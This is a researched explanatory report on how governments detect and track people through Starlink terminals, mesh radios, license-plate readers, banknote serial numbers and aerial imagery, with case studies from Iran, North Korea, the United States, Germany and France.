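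Operators can jam terminals without knowing who owns a dish or where it is, so nobody has to follow up at individual homes. Jamming also needs far fewer machines than a search. In Euromaidan Press' *Russia has found way to jam Starlink and take down Ukraine’s drones* (2026), an adviser to Ukraine's Defence Ministry says a Russian jammer can suppress Starlink over 20 square kilometres. If it worked equally well among tall buildings, about 35 jammers would cover Tehran. But when the jammers move on or break down, the terminals work again.

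A jammer is also much easier to find than a dish, because it has to send a strong signal over a wide area. Ukrainian forces destroyed the first of these Russian jammers on 14 June 2026, around the time they identified the system. *Mystery GPS jammer in Iran becomes test for NASA satellites' capabilities* describes a test of NASA's satellites on a jammer near Shiraz that has been active since the start of 2026. The researchers already knew the jammer's position from other intelligence, and one group of satellites located it to within 4.33 kilometres. A circle of that radius covers about 59 square kilometres, so the same precision would be useless for finding a dish in a city.

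### What Iran says it can locate

On 17 March 2026, Iran's Intelligence Ministry announced that it had seized hundreds of Starlink systems in a nationwide operation. The ministry said it had located the systems and monitored their users' activity, according to The Morning's *Iran says it seized hundreds of Starlink terminals, state media reports* (2026).

Iranian officials had described a much weaker position to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that coordinates the use of radio frequencies. Iran has complained to an ITU board about Starlink since March 2023. *Provision of Starlink satellite services*, ITU's collection of the board's decisions on the case, records Iran's position in March 2026 that it had no equipment to identify and locate all the unauthorised terminals in its territory. ITU's minutes of that month's meeting date the submission to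 25 February, three days before the war. Iran also blamed its difficult geography and the terminals' small size.

Only registered ITU users can read the full text of Iran's next filing, *Submission by the Administration of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). But according to the ITU board's decisions from its following meeting, Iran again reported difficulty finding all the terminals. The meeting ended in early July, more than three months after the ministry announced its nationwide operation.

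The statements can both be true, because Iran could find hundreds of terminals without being able to find them all. Both were also useful to the people who made them. The ministry wanted to frighten users, while the officials who dealt with the ITU wanted SpaceX to switch the terminals off, and argued for this partly on the grounds that Iran could not find them. The ITU board complained more than once that Iran had not explained what it had tried. However, Cheng, a board member, doubted that many countries had the necessary equipment, and the technical obstacles make Iran's account to the ITU more plausible than a claim that it could find terminals at will.

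SpaceX has much better information. The ITU board concluded that the company can locate terminals and disable them remotely. SpaceX had recently disabled more than 2,500 terminals in one area. Uren connects the shutoff to criminal compounds that run online scams, and says SpaceX acted only after a US congressional committee announced an investigation.

A Starlink user in Iran is therefore offline only from the Iranian government's point of view. SpaceX, a US company, holds the record that would expose the terminal. If SpaceX did what Iran asks, it could remotely penalize every user in the country at once, without Iranian officers having to visit their homes.

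The ITU board has urged Norway and the United States, which registered Starlink's satellite systems with the ITU, to make SpaceX disable the terminals in Iran. Norway replied that checking the location of every terminal was impractical and that the rules did not require it to force a shutdown. *Review of the Islamic Republic of Iran's letter*, by the internet freedom group ASL19, says that the board agreed with Norway in November 2025 and wanted Iran to identify specific terminals first. The published decision contradicts this, requiring SpaceX to help even if Iran had not found every terminal. But the board has no power to suspend Starlink's frequencies, so its decisions have changed nothing in Iran. Iran summoned Norway's ambassador over the dispute on 4 October, according to *Iran's War on Starlink Has Entered a New Phase* (Hakamian, 2026), an article for the National Council of Resistance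 of Iran, which seeks to overthrow the government.

SpaceX does use its control when its own interests or those of the United States are at stake. Gulf News' *Elon Musk in spotlight* summarises a Washington Post investigation into whether Iranian forces had used Starlink to direct attack drones. On 1 March an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a base in Kuwait. Within hours, SpaceX began requiring identity checks for terminals on aircraft flying faster than 100 miles per hour. The company has called the report of Iranian military use "patently false". Al-Monitor's *Iran calls seized Starlink gear 'lawful spoils'* (2026) reports that on 30 November Iran's foreign ministry spokesman neither confirmed nor denied such use, but described the terminals Iran had seized as "lawful spoils".

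### How many terminals Iran has seized

Digital activists estimate that there are about 50,000 terminals in Iran. The police figures are small by comparison.

| Period | Terminals seized | People arrested or detained | Share of 50,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late March to late December 2025 | 108 | not given | 0.2% |
| Operation reported in late March 2026 | 139 | 46 | 0.3% |
| Four months to late August 2026 | 997 | 163 | 2.0% |

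The Jerusalem Post gives the 2025 figure, an increase of 881 per cent on the same period a year earlier, when the police must have seized about 11 terminals. heise online's *Iranian authorities confiscate Starlink terminals and arrest sellers* attributes the March figures to an Iranian news agency, by way of Bloomberg. TRT Haber's *İran polisi* reports that the head of Iran's economic security police announced the August figures. The Intelligence Ministry's separate claim of "hundreds" may overlap with the police figures.

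At the rate of the four months to August, the police would need almost 17 years to seize 50,000 terminals, even if nobody smuggled in more. The estimate of 50,000 is uncertain, and many of those terminals may be in storage. If only 10,000 were in use and all the seized terminals were among them, the police would have taken about 10 per cent in four months, which would be a serious risk for users.

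The police seized three terminals for every arrest in March and six for every detention in the four months to August. A household normally needs only one, so smugglers and sellers probably held many of these terminals, although the police may also have confiscated some from homes without detaining anyone.

### How police reached the people they arrested

The cases reported in some detail support this. In Kurdistan province, police found 51 terminals hidden among household goods in what appeared to be ordinary border transport. In January the Intelligence Ministry said it had intercepted a large shipment bound for provinces with unrest, according to haqqin.az's *Иранская разведка перехватила Starlink* (2026). The ministry listed 743 modems and 799 mobile phones alongside Starlink terminals. Inspecting a lorry requires no radio detection, and one search can turn up more terminals than weeks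 of driving around a city looking for signals.

Odoğlu (2026) reports in *İran polisi* that the police figures for August came from operations that also seized 7,556 illegal cryptocurrency miners. These operations look more like a general campaign against smuggled electronics than a series of successful searches for satellite signals.

The authorities can also identify users through sellers. Prinsloo and Newman (2026), in *Iran's Crackdown on Starlink Sellers Hits Rare Link to Internet*, describe the March arrests as part of a crackdown on both sales and use. During the operation, the authorities also blocked several users' bank accounts. They can impose that penalty remotely, but they need a name, which a radio signal from a roof does not provide. The names may have come from the sellers' messages or payment records. If so, a user missing from the telephone company's records could still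 have appeared in a seller's.

SOFX's *Iran Targets Starlink Users Amid Anti-Regime Protests* (2026) cites Amir Rashidi of the US digital rights group Miaan, who said the authorities began searching for dishes and confiscating them in western Tehran during the second weekend of January. Opposition sources described house-to-house searches at the same time. If officers searched every house in a street, they didn't need to detect dishes first, but they needed a lot of staff. They may instead have used drones, receivers or neighbours' reports to choose which houses to search.

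In April police raided a rented flat in Tehran's Yusefabad district and accused the occupants of using Starlink to send information to foreign intelligence services. Report's *Iranian police arrest individuals accused of espionage using Starlink devices* (2026) repeats the accusation but does not explain what led police to the flat. On 17 November Press TV's *Iran dismantles terrorist cells in Kordestan, seizes 70 Starlink devices* (2026) announced the arrest of nine people it called separatist militants. Press TV belongs to the Iranian state, which has an interest in linking Starlink to terrorism. The 70 devices amount to nearly eight per arrest, which again fits a stock of equipment better than a family's dish.

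The Jerusalem Post makes the most direct claim of technical detection, saying that the security agencies use trucks to trace the dishes' signals and immediately seize the equipment. It gives no source and no example of an arrest. Such trucks could well exist, since the method is old and well understood. But according to the head of Holistic Resilience, a group that helps to supply the terminals, Iran's communications minister was still ordering new measures in the spring to locate them. The minister would have had less reason to do so if the trucks had been working well.

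### Phones that pass messages to one another

Mesh apps don't need a dish. Bridgefy, which protesters used in Hong Kong in 2019, and Bitchat, which Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey released in 2025, both use Bluetooth, a short-range radio. A phone broadcasts a message to every phone in range that has the app. Each of those phones broadcasts it again, so the message spreads through the crowd until it reaches its recipient.

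Each message carries a counter that falls by one at every hop, and phones discard the message when the counter reaches zero so that it doesn't circulate forever. Bitchat allows up to seven hops. If each hop covered 30 metres, a message could travel about 210 metres without anybody moving. A mesh network works well in a packed square but poorly in a city where few people have the app. It also can't get a video out of the country unless one of the phones can reach a Starlink terminal or something similar.

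Meshtastic uses small, separate radios that people usually pair with their phones. The radios send short text messages over several kilometres in good conditions, but are too slow for pictures or video.

A nearby receiver can detect when a device is transmitting and how strong its signal is, even if the message is encrypted. A mesh app also has to announce itself so that other copies of the app can recognise it, and police software could look for the same announcement. Meshtastic leaves the identifying numbers of the sending and receiving radios unencrypted so that other radios can pass messages on. Someone who listens for long enough could use these numbers to work out which radios often communicate.

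A poorly designed mesh app can reveal far more. *Mesh Messaging in Large-scale Protests* (2021), by the cryptographer Martin Albrecht and colleagues, showed that the version of Bridgefy protesters had been using let an attacker track users, map who communicated with whom, read their messages and impersonate them. An attacker could also shut down the whole network with a single malicious message. Bridgefy has since changed its encryption.

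The range of the radio largely determines how police could use these weaknesses. A Bluetooth receiver generally has to be within tens of metres of a phone, so officers would need to be in or near the crowd, where they could already see people. A Meshtastic radio can be detected from much farther away and, unlike a dish, usually transmits in all directions. That makes it a better target for direction finding, although it may send only short messages with long gaps between them.

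### Telling one transmitter from another

Phones regularly change the address they broadcast over Bluetooth so that a shop or a stalker cannot track them from day to day. Radio fingerprinting is meant to get around this. Tiny manufacturing differences make every transmitter unique. For example, one phone's frequency may be slightly too high, or its signal may be distorted in a particular way. Software can measure these faults and use them to recognise the phone after its address has changed.

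Hadi Givehchian and colleagues at the University of California San Diego tested this in *Evaluating Physical-Layer BLE Location Tracking Attacks on Mobile Devices* (2022). They recorded 162 devices in places such as coffee shops and found that about 40 per cent had a unique fingerprint. In a busier location, 47 per cent of 647 devices did. A phone's fingerprint also shifts as its temperature changes, for instance when its owner plays a game. The researchers concluded that the method could track some people but was sometimes unreliable.

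A neural network can learn radio fingerprints from raw recordings without an engineer choosing which faults to measure, but it may also learn the surroundings. Amani Al-Shawabka and colleagues tested this with 20 radios built from identical circuits for *Exposing the Fingerprint* (2020). Accuracy fell from 85 to 9 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for guessing, because of changes in the path between transmitter and receiver, such as different reflections. Gait programs have a similar weakness when they learn people's outfits along with their walks.

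Machine learning is more useful for sorting signals by type. A receiver in a city picks up thousands of transmissions from headphones, cars, doorbells and delivery scanners. A neural network trained on labelled recordings can discard the familiar ones and send the rest to an operator, who could not examine them all. Suppose it sorts 100,000 signals a day, of which 20 come from mesh radios. If it wrongly keeps 1 per cent of the other signals, the operator must check about 1,000 signals to find those 20. Machine learning adds less for Starlink, because its repeated pattern is already known and a simple calculation can find it. The software cannot recover a signal that was too weak to reach the receiver in either case.

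Like a gait template, a radio fingerprint must be linked to a person before it can identify them. Police could record a phone's fingerprint at a checkpoint while checking its owner's identity card, then look for the same phone near a protest.

The Iranian seizures and arrests described above involved dishes, modems and phones, and none of the announcements mentions anyone police found through a mesh app. Mesh users were not necessarily safe, since a smuggled dish is contraband that police can display to reporters more easily than an app on an ordinary phone. Officials in Xinjiang, who listed use of the file-sharing app Zapya as a reason for detention, could find it without a radio receiver by looking at an unlocked phone.

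### North Korea's border phones

North Korea has hunted illegal radio signals for much longer. People near its northern border use smuggled Chinese mobile phones, which connect to masts on the Chinese side and so leave no record with a North Korean network. They use the phones to trade, receive money and speak to relatives who have fled. Former residents interviewed for Amnesty International's report *Connection Denied* (2016) said that security agents used detection equipment to find people making these calls and that the government also jammed the signals.

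Phones on Chinese networks are easier to find in North Korea than satellite terminals are in Iran, for two reasons. A phone sends its signal in many directions, while a terminal sends it mainly upward, and the phone works only within range of a Chinese mast. The border is about 1,400 kilometres long, so if Chinese signals reached 10 kilometres into North Korea, the agents would have to search about 14,000 square kilometres, less than 1 per cent of the area of Iran.

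A detector works only while somebody is on the phone, and agents have to reach the caller before the call ends or the caller moves away. Callers they caught could face prison or forced labour, but some avoided punishment by paying a bribe. A better detector would have led agents to more callers, but it would not have made the agents harder to bribe.

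## Cars, couriers and cash on American roads

A driver can leave their phone at home, but American law still requires a registered license plate on the car. Automatic plate readers photograph passing vehicles, turn each plate into text and store it with the time and place. A single reading reveals little, but software can use thousands of them to work out where a car usually goes and detect when it goes somewhere else.

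In November 2025 the Associated Press (AP) revealed that the US Border Patrol was using such records to choose which drivers to stop. *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025) describes a programme that monitors millions of drivers nationwide. It began about a decade ago to catch smugglers near the border, but its cameras now reach as far as Detroit and the roads towards Chicago. Many sit inside ordinary traffic barrels. The Border Patrol also uses data from readers belonging to the Drug Enforcement Administration, local police and private companies. Through one company, Flock Safety, it had access for a time to at least 1,600 readers in 22 states.

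When the software flags a car, agents can look at the record and ask local police to stop the driver. The officer then cites something minor, such as speeding or an air freshener that blocks the view. Police call this a "whisper stop", because the driver does not learn that a federal agent requested it.

### From plate readings to suspicion

Most police forces use plate readers to look for particular cars. They keep a "hotlist" of plates for stolen cars and drivers with outstanding warrants. According to Reason's *San Jose's 'Creepy' and 'Deeply Intrusive' ALPR Camera System Is Unconstitutional* (2026), readers in the Californian city recorded more than 360 million images in 2024, and about 0.25 per cent of them, or 900,000, matched a hotlist. The Border Patrol's software also uses readings that match no hotlist.

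A trip Alek Schott made in 2022 shows what such software can measure. He drove from Houston to Carrizo Springs, Texas, spent the night in a hotel about 80 miles from the Mexican border, went to a business meeting with a colleague and drove home. A reader on the highway could record him going south one day and north the next, and the time between the two readings is his turnaround time. The software can count similar trips over several months to find their frequency. It can also work out a car's route from the order in which readers record it, and compare that route with the ones other drivers take between the same places. A car that leaves the main road before a checkpoint and reappears beyond it may have avoided the checkpoint on purpose.

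Software can also look for cars travelling together, since smugglers sometimes send one car ahead to watch for police. On a road with 1,000 cars an hour, about 17 others pass a reader within 30 seconds of any given car, so one close pair of readings isn't evidence that two cars are travelling together. Two cars that stay close on several days are probably connected, but their drivers may be relatives, or workmates heading for the same site.

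Tau and Burke could not determine how the Border Patrol's algorithm defines a quick turnaround or an odd route. One standard way to combine such clues is to measure how much more common each is among smuggling trips than among other trips. In this example, with invented numbers, one trip in 10,000 on a road is for smuggling.

| Clue | Share of smuggling trips | Share of other trips | Effect on the odds | Chance of smuggling, with this clue and those above |
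| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | – | 1 in 10,000 |
| Quick return from the border | 60% | 3% | × 20 | about 1 in 500 |
| Rental car | 30% | 10% | × 3 | about 1 in 170 |
| Back road | 40% | 5% | × 8 | about 1 in 22 |

The three clues together multiply the odds of smuggling by 480, but 21 of every 22 trips that show all three are innocent. The true result would probably be worse, because multiplying the clues' effects assumes that the clues are unrelated. Business travellers often make short trips in rental cars, so the second clue adds less than the table shows. The Border Patrol would also struggle to find the right percentages, since it usually learns what a car contained only if somebody searches it.

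Smugglers make short trips to the border, but so do people visiting family. Tau and Burke read messages in which agents and Texas deputies exchanged tips based on little more than a quick trip to the region. Agents have also treated slow trips as suspicious. The Independent's *Privacy activists call on California to remove covert license plate readers* describes a 2024 case in which an agent stopped a Nissan Altima partly because it had taken six hours to travel about 50 miles from the border. Jacobs's *Hidden license plate readers in California are feeding a federal surveillance system* reports that agents detained a woman in 2023 after what they called a "circuitous route" between Los Angeles and Phoenix. The authorities alleged smuggling in both cases and pursued charges or seizures, so these suspicions may have been sound. Still, if agents treat both quick and slow trips as suspicious,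 they will flag many innocent drivers.

### A courier stopped in Kingsville

Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo drove for Paquetería El Guero, a small trucking company that carries household goods to families in Mexico. In February 2025 he was taking packages from immigrant communities in South Carolina to the border city of Brownsville, Texas. He was also carrying thousands of dollars in cash. His supervisor said it came directly from customers, who were used to paying that way.

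He drove down US Route 77, a road the authorities watch for smuggled drugs, money and people. The Border Patrol told police in Kingsville, about 100 miles from the border, that a black Dodge pickup with a white trailer might contain contraband. Officer Richard Beltran stopped him for driving 50 miles per hour where the limit was 45.

A truck on a long highway is easier to intercept than Dana on her bicycle, because police know which way it is heading and can wait further along the road. If a reader records the truck travelling at 60 miles per hour, an officer 20 miles ahead has about 20 minutes to prepare, and each additional reader the truck passes updates its position.

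Officers used data from plate readers to question Gutierrez Lugo about his route. Under the US constitution, they needed either his permission or good reason to expect evidence of a crime to search the truck. The ACLU of Maine, a civil liberties group, says intimidated drivers often give permission. Gutierrez Lugo gave his, and Border Patrol agents arrived to help, but nobody found any contraband. Beltran arrested him anyway because of the cash, on suspicion of money laundering and organised crime.

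The plate readers could not have detected that money. Officers found it only by searching the truck, and it then became the main evidence against him. Cash is a weak clue, like a silent phone in Xinjiang, because many people have an innocent explanation for either.

Prosecutors brought no criminal charges and eventually dropped their attempt to keep the cash, the truck and the trailer. They could make the attempt because American law allows civil forfeiture, which lets the authorities take property they link to a crime without convicting its owner. Luis Barrios, who owns the company, estimates that he spent $20,000 on legal fees to clear his driver's name and recover the trailer. Someone who lost $5,000 this way might reasonably give up rather than spend $20,000 to get it back.

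### How often the flags are right

Nobody outside the government knows how many drivers the programme has led police to stop. One former agent in California told Tau and Burke that it found contraband 85 per cent of the time once he learned which patterns to look for. A former official from another part of the Border Patrol knew of no successful seizure based solely on plate patterns. Both accounts could be right, because an experienced agent may have had other intelligence before asking for a stop.

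Deputy Joel Babb stopped Schott on a tip from the Border Patrol. Deputies held Schott at the roadside for more than an hour, searched his car and found nothing. "Nine times out of 10, this is what happens," Babb said. Schott's lawyers took this to mean that most of the sheriff's department's searches find nothing suspicious. A success rate of one in ten would still be about twice that of the invented example, but a roadside remark is much weaker evidence than a count.

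Secrecy makes mistakes even harder to count. Babb testified that he writes "subsequent to prior knowledge" in his reports to acknowledge a tip without revealing much about it. Former officials said the Border Patrol had even proposed dropping charges to avoid disclosing details of its hidden readers. Drivers whom police search and release have little reason to suspect more than bad luck, so few are likely to complain. Schott did sue, and his case was still pending when Tau and Burke published their investigation.

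US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the Border Patrol's parent agency, told AP that plate readers help it identify threats and disrupt criminal networks. It said that a "stringent, multi-layered policy framework" and constitutional protections govern their use, but that it couldn't describe specific operations for national security reasons. The rules may well be strict, but without figures on stops and searches, outsiders can't tell how well they protect innocent drivers.

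The programme depends on local officers, and the federal government pays for plate readers and some of the officers' overtime through a grant scheme called Operation Stonegarden. In 2025 Congress allocated $450 million to the scheme for the next four financial years, up from $342 million over the previous four. Agents and deputies also help one another informally. In a WhatsApp group whose messages AP obtained, an officer posted a photograph of a driver's licence and said the person was in the country illegally. A member labelled "bp Intel" asked if the officer needed the Border Patrol, and an agent was soon on the way.

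### Bank records, phones and watches

The Border Patrol also selects drivers by how they use money. 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* revealed units called Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams, which pass tips to local police about people not suspected of any particular crime. Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data* describes the case of Kyle William Olson, who was driving across Montana in May 2026. An analyst had noticed "financial activity patterns commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity" and checked his criminal record. A highway patrol sergeant then stopped him, officially for an obstructed number plate. The authorities charged Olson with driving under the influence and later with possessing marijuana he intended to distribute.

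CBP would not say what financial activity it monitors or whether it obtains warrants. It may not always need them, because the Supreme Court decided in 1976 that people have a weaker claim to privacy in records they hand to a bank. Someone who relies on cash leaves much less financial activity for analysts to examine.

In June 2026, 404 Media's *This Company Will Add Phone, AirPod, and Smartwatch Trackers* described another new product, SignalTrace, which is aimed at the people inside the car. Made by the defence company Leonardo, it adds radio receivers to plate readers to pick up identifiers from phones, watches and other devices. The software then links a number plate to devices that often travel together.

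A receiver also picks up signals from neighbouring cars, so one pass does not show which device was in which vehicle. Suppose it detects 30 devices each time a certain car passes. Most belong to other drivers and change from day to day, but if the same watch appears nine times out of ten, it probably belongs to someone who uses that car. A device that regularly changes its broadcast address, as phones do over Bluetooth, would be harder to link to a car. But a watch that kept the same address could reveal that its owner had switched to a friend's car.

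Leonardo's *Beyond License Plates* says the system works without "identifying individuals", which is accurate for a list of device numbers alone. Once the software links a device to a plate, however, police can look up the car's registered owner, a possibility that Android Authority's *Forget Flock* (2026) raises. The article also warns that the system could flag innocent people because of the cars their devices have been in. SignalTrace would have nothing to record from a passenger who carried no device, but a former official told AP that some of the Border Patrol's cameras can photograph a driver's face as well as the plate.

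### Baltimore's unnamed dots

From May to October 2020, Baltimore police tried to track people as well as cars, using planes whose cameras recorded outdoor movement second by second. The images were too coarse to show what anyone looked like, so each person appeared only as a moving dot. Analysts started at a crime scene and followed the dots that left it. When a dot passed a street camera or license plate reader, they checked that device's record for a face or a plate.

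RAND's *Preliminary Report Suggests Baltimore Aerial Investigation Research Pilot* (2021) found modest benefits from the city's trial of surveillance planes. The trial was meant to use three planes, but it began with one, added a second after nearly two months and never used the third. Because of this, and because the planes flew only in daylight, they supplied evidence for just 10 per cent of the murders, shootings, armed robberies and carjackings they were meant to help solve. Among crimes that police had not solved within a day, those with aerial evidence had a clearance rate 7 percentage points higher than similar cases without it. RAND estimated that the planes may have helped to solve 11 additional serious crimes in six months, but its figures were preliminary. The charity Arnold Ventures paid for both the trial and the evaluation.

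According to figures from partway through the trial, reported by the Daily Herald, police had made an arrest in 17 of the 81 cases with analysed aerial images (21 per cent), compared with 16 per cent of 697 other cases. At the lower rate, the 81 cases would have produced about 13 arrests, only four fewer.

Civil liberties groups challenged the flights in court, where the city's lawyers argued that police could follow a person for at most 12 hours. The Policing Project (2020), a New York University group that the city had commissioned to audit the programme, told the court that this was wrong because analysts could use ground cameras to find the start of a new track and so follow people across several days. For one report, analysts traced a car for three days and listed 11 places where it had stopped. In another investigation, they watched the home of a suspect's mother for two days and tracked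 her visitors. The contractor also kept most of the images indefinitely, although the city had said it would delete them after 45 days unless they led to an arrest.

The Policing Project's *Civil Rights & Civil Liberties Audit of Baltimore’s Aerial Investigation Research* reports that the full appeals court later ruled that the programme violated the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches.

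### Lawsuits over plate records

Courts have mostly allowed plate readers, reasoning that they record cars on public roads. In June 2026 the Policing Project and others tried to change that by suing Westchester County, just north of New York City, over its network of nearly 600 readers. WTOP News' *Motorists sue Westchester County over 1.6 billion license plate scans* (2026) reports that the county has shared its records with more than 50 outside agencies. The plaintiffs say the readers captured one woman's car 1,134 times between 2023 and 2026, roughly once a day, and another's more than 2,400 times. A police officer would learn almost nothing about a driver from seeing her car once, but more than 1,000 sightings could show where she works and whom she visits.

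In April 2026 the Institute for Justice, the law firm that represents Schott, sued San Jose to make police delete or lock plate records after 24 hours unless they have a warrant or a recognised exception applies. The city keeps the records for a month. A 24-hour limit would do little harm to hotlist checks, because the software can check a plate against the list as the car passes, but it would make a driver's routine very hard to learn.

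A Supreme Court ruling in June may help these plaintiffs. A critic of SignalTrace quoted by TechNewsWorld said the court had found that police intrude on Fourth Amendment privacy when they access a user's location history. Judges could still treat plate readings differently, because a phone can record its position far more often than a car passes a reader.

Political pressure has had mixed results. After AP's investigation, Senator Edward Markey demanded details from CBP, according to OPB's *Lawmakers question legality of Border Patrol license plate reader program* (2025). Flock paused its pilot programmes with federal agencies, and some states and cities restricted data sharing or cancelled contracts. In February 2026 more than two dozen groups asked California's governor to remove about 40 covert readers near the Mexican border. A month later, residents noticed new ones that appeared to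 belong to the Border Patrol, according to The Markup's *He saw an abandoned trailer. Then, he uncovered a surveillance network* (2026).

Biometric Update's *DHS accused of tracking immigration observers and retaliating through Global Entry* describes another lawsuit, in which three US citizens say federal agents photographed, scanned or identified them as they observed immigration operations. Each then lost Global Entry, which speeds approved travellers through border checks at airports. One lost it three days after an agent addressed her by name and told her he had face recognition. CBP denies revoking memberships in retaliation for protected speech. If the plaintiffs are right, the government penalised them remotely, using information that agents had to collect in person.

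### What a banknote's number can reveal

Banknotes can be identified too, because machines that count, sort or accept money can read their serial numbers. *Cash Tracking* (Schwarzbeck and Lagies, 2025), an investigation for the German website netzpolitik.org, found that police and companies increasingly use these readings. One sorting machine used by central banks processes up to 120,000 notes an hour, according to Centrum.cz's *Hotovost přestala být automaticky anonymní*.

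German police have recorded the numbers of ransom notes since at least the 1970s, then hoped to come across them again. Elephant & Castle, a Frankfurt company, searches a wider range of banknotes for prosecutors, using serial numbers that a German cash transport firm sends it with the time and place of each reading. Its chief executive, Gerrit Stehle, says that in one case a suspect claimed some money was fresh from the bank, but the readings showed it was much older. A prosecutor whose office tested the database said investigators had used it in a "manageable number of cases". heise online's *Bill tracking* reports that Germany's central bank tested comprehensive processing of serial numbers but decided against it in 2020.

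A consortium of 10,800 American law enforcement agencies operates cash-counting machines and a shared database of banknote serial numbers. In Hawaii, investigators seized money from a drug dealer's customer, recorded the serial numbers, returned the notes, and then traced them to the wholesaler.

The strongest link between a banknote and a person comes from a cash machine, which can record the note's serial number alongside the customer's account. China requires its cash machines to do this for every note they dispense. Cash centres, where transport firms take shops' earnings to be counted, can also sort serial numbers by depositor.

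Suppose every cash machine and cash centre in Dana's city keeps such records. Tom, who has a bank account, withdraws a 20-dollar note. People then spend it three times before a supermarket deposits it.

| Day | What happens | What the database records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monday | Tom withdraws the note | Serial number, Tom's account, machine and time |
| Tuesday | Tom buys vegetables from a market trader | Nothing |
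| Wednesday | The trader pays Dana for carrying a message | Nothing |
| Thursday | Dana buys bread at a supermarket | Nothing |
| Friday | A cash centre counts the supermarket's earnings | Serial number, supermarket's account and time |

The database shows that Tom's note reached the supermarket within four days, but it has no record of the trader or Dana, who both held the note. Someone searching it could reasonably but wrongly conclude that Tom had shopped there. Katanbafteh (2026) writes in *Kriminalitätsbekämpfung auf Kosten der Freiheitsrechte* that a person who hands over banknotes leaves no trace if the recipient also stays silent.

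Tracking many notes can reveal more than tracking a single note. If one in 1,000 notes withdrawn in the city normally ends up in a certain clinic's deposits, we would expect none of the 50 notes Tom withdraws in a year to do so. If five do, Tom or somebody he regularly pays probably goes to the clinic. Marit Hansen, a German data protection commissioner, warns that cash will lose its anonymity as machines record notes at more times and places. Dana would be harder to trace this way than Tom, because she doesn't withdraw or deposit notes through an account in her name.

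In a 2018 patent application, Stehle describes deposit machines at petrol stations that would save video footage when they detected a wanted banknote. Police could then run face recognition on the person who had just paid.

Governments also monitor cash by amount. American banks must report cash deposits or withdrawals that total more than $10,000 in a day, and splitting a sum to avoid the report is a crime. From July 2027 the European Union will ban business payments of more than €10,000 in cash, according to *Bargeld-Obergrenze ab 2027* (Frank, 2026). These rules do not affect Dana's $20, and the sums families paid Gutierrez Lugo's company were presumably far too small to trigger a bank report.

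Frank Buckenhofer, who chairs a police union in Germany's customs service, wants officers to check couriers' stories against banknote readings. If someone carrying a million euros said it was a grandmother's savings, officers could see whether machines had read any of the notes in the previous 48 hours. The same check might have helped Gutierrez Lugo. Readings showing that his notes had recently come from many different cash machines in South Carolina would have fitted his supervisor's account, but could not have proved it, because people who buy drugs use cash machines too.

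## Undeclared swimming pools and untracked ships seen from above

Planes and satellites can photograph a whole country or coastline, while a plate reader records only the cars that drive past it. France's tax authority uses computer vision, software that finds objects in pictures, to search aerial photographs for undeclared swimming pools and buildings. Researchers use it on satellite images to find ships missing from public tracking data. Both compare what the pictures show with existing records. The French authority can usually act on a mismatch by posting a letter, but anyone who wants to stop an untracked ship has to find it again.

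### How France finds a pool

A permanent pool raises the taxable value of a French home, so the owner has to declare it. In autumn 2021 the tax authority (DGFiP) began testing a system called Foncier innovant in nine departments. According to a 2025 report by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, the system uses aerial photographs that the national mapping institute takes of the entire country every three years, at a resolution of 25 centimetres. A pool measuring 8 metres by 4 therefore covers about 500 pixels, enough to show its shape and colour.

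Software extracts the outlines and coordinates of pools and buildings from the photographs. A second program compares these outlines with what owners have declared. If a photograph shows a pool that isn't in the records, an official examines the case. The DGFiP writes to the owner only if the official agrees that something is missing from the records.

The trial added 20,356 pools to the tax rolls, according to DGFiP's *L’intelligence artificielle au service de la lutte contre la fraude* (2022). That equalled 5.7 per cent of the pools taxed in the nine departments, ranging from 2.6 per cent in Alpes-Maritimes to 12.8 per cent in Ardèche. Local councils gained nearly €10 million, of which €5.7 million was back tax for earlier years. The other €4.1 million recurs every year, but that is only about €200 a pool, so sending inspectors to look for undeclared pools would hardly pay.

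The DGFiP extended the search to the rest of mainland France in autumn 2022. By June 2023 it had contacted more than 120,000 owners, and it expected about €40 million in extra tax in 2024.

### Why the tax office accepts so many mistakes

The DGFiP told parliament that more than 60 per cent of the automatic detections are wrong. A union official quoted by The Connexion said that the error rate was close to 90 per cent at first and later fell to between 55 and 60 per cent. ActuIA's *AI and tax fraud* reports another union's figure of three or four wrong detections in ten during the trial. Each figure is the share of all detections that were wrong. The equivalent figure for London's face recognition cameras was 0.5 per cent.

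The software has mistaken farm tarpaulins and solar panels for pools. In France's overseas territories, it had to be trained to ignore blue roofs. It can also assign a real pool to the wrong person, particularly when the pool is closer to a neighbour's house than to its owner's.

The DGFiP could have chosen a stricter setting, but says that the software would then have missed more untaxed pools. Police face the same choice when they set the threshold for a face match. A mistake does much less harm in the tax office's case, because an official can reject a tarpaulin from a desk and nobody gets stopped in the street. Officials also have time to check, since a pool will still be there next month. After their check, more than 94 per cent of the owners contacted in the trial confirmed that their pool was taxable.

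If 60 per cent of detections were wrong, officials would have had to examine about 300,000 of them to produce 120,000 letters. At two minutes each (an invented figure), that is 10,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for six people. One inspector visiting ten addresses a day would need about 140 years to check them all. A program that is usually wrong can therefore still save a great deal of labour if its results are quick to check.

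Some cases take longer than two minutes. A pool is taxable, even when empty, if it is fixed to the ground and can't be moved without being demolished. Officials often can't tell this from a photograph, so they have to discuss it with the owner. According to the Assemblée nationale, some owners acted in good faith because their builder had told them the pool would not be taxed.

### What makes a letter enough

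The photograph completes two of the four steps from detection to action, because a pool stays where it was when the plane flew over. The property register, which is much older than the software, supplies the owner's name and address. Without it, the DGFiP could map the pools but would not know whom to bill.

The tax authority can also penalize owners remotely. An owner can owe up to four times the annual tax to cover past years, plus a €150 fine for failing to declare on time. If the owner ignores the letter, the authority can still tax the pool and collect the money from a bank account or, eventually, against the value of the house. Someone who owns a house in their own name can therefore be easy to reach even without a phone or a bank card.

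Tenants are harder to identify from aerial photographs. Suppose Dana, the courier in the earlier examples, rents a shed in somebody's garden and pays in cash. A photograph could reveal the shed, but the letter would go to her landlord, and the tax office would learn nothing about her. The landlord might still ask her to leave. If she had built a hut on land with no registered owner, there would be nobody to write to, and an official would have to visit.

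### From pools to garden sheds

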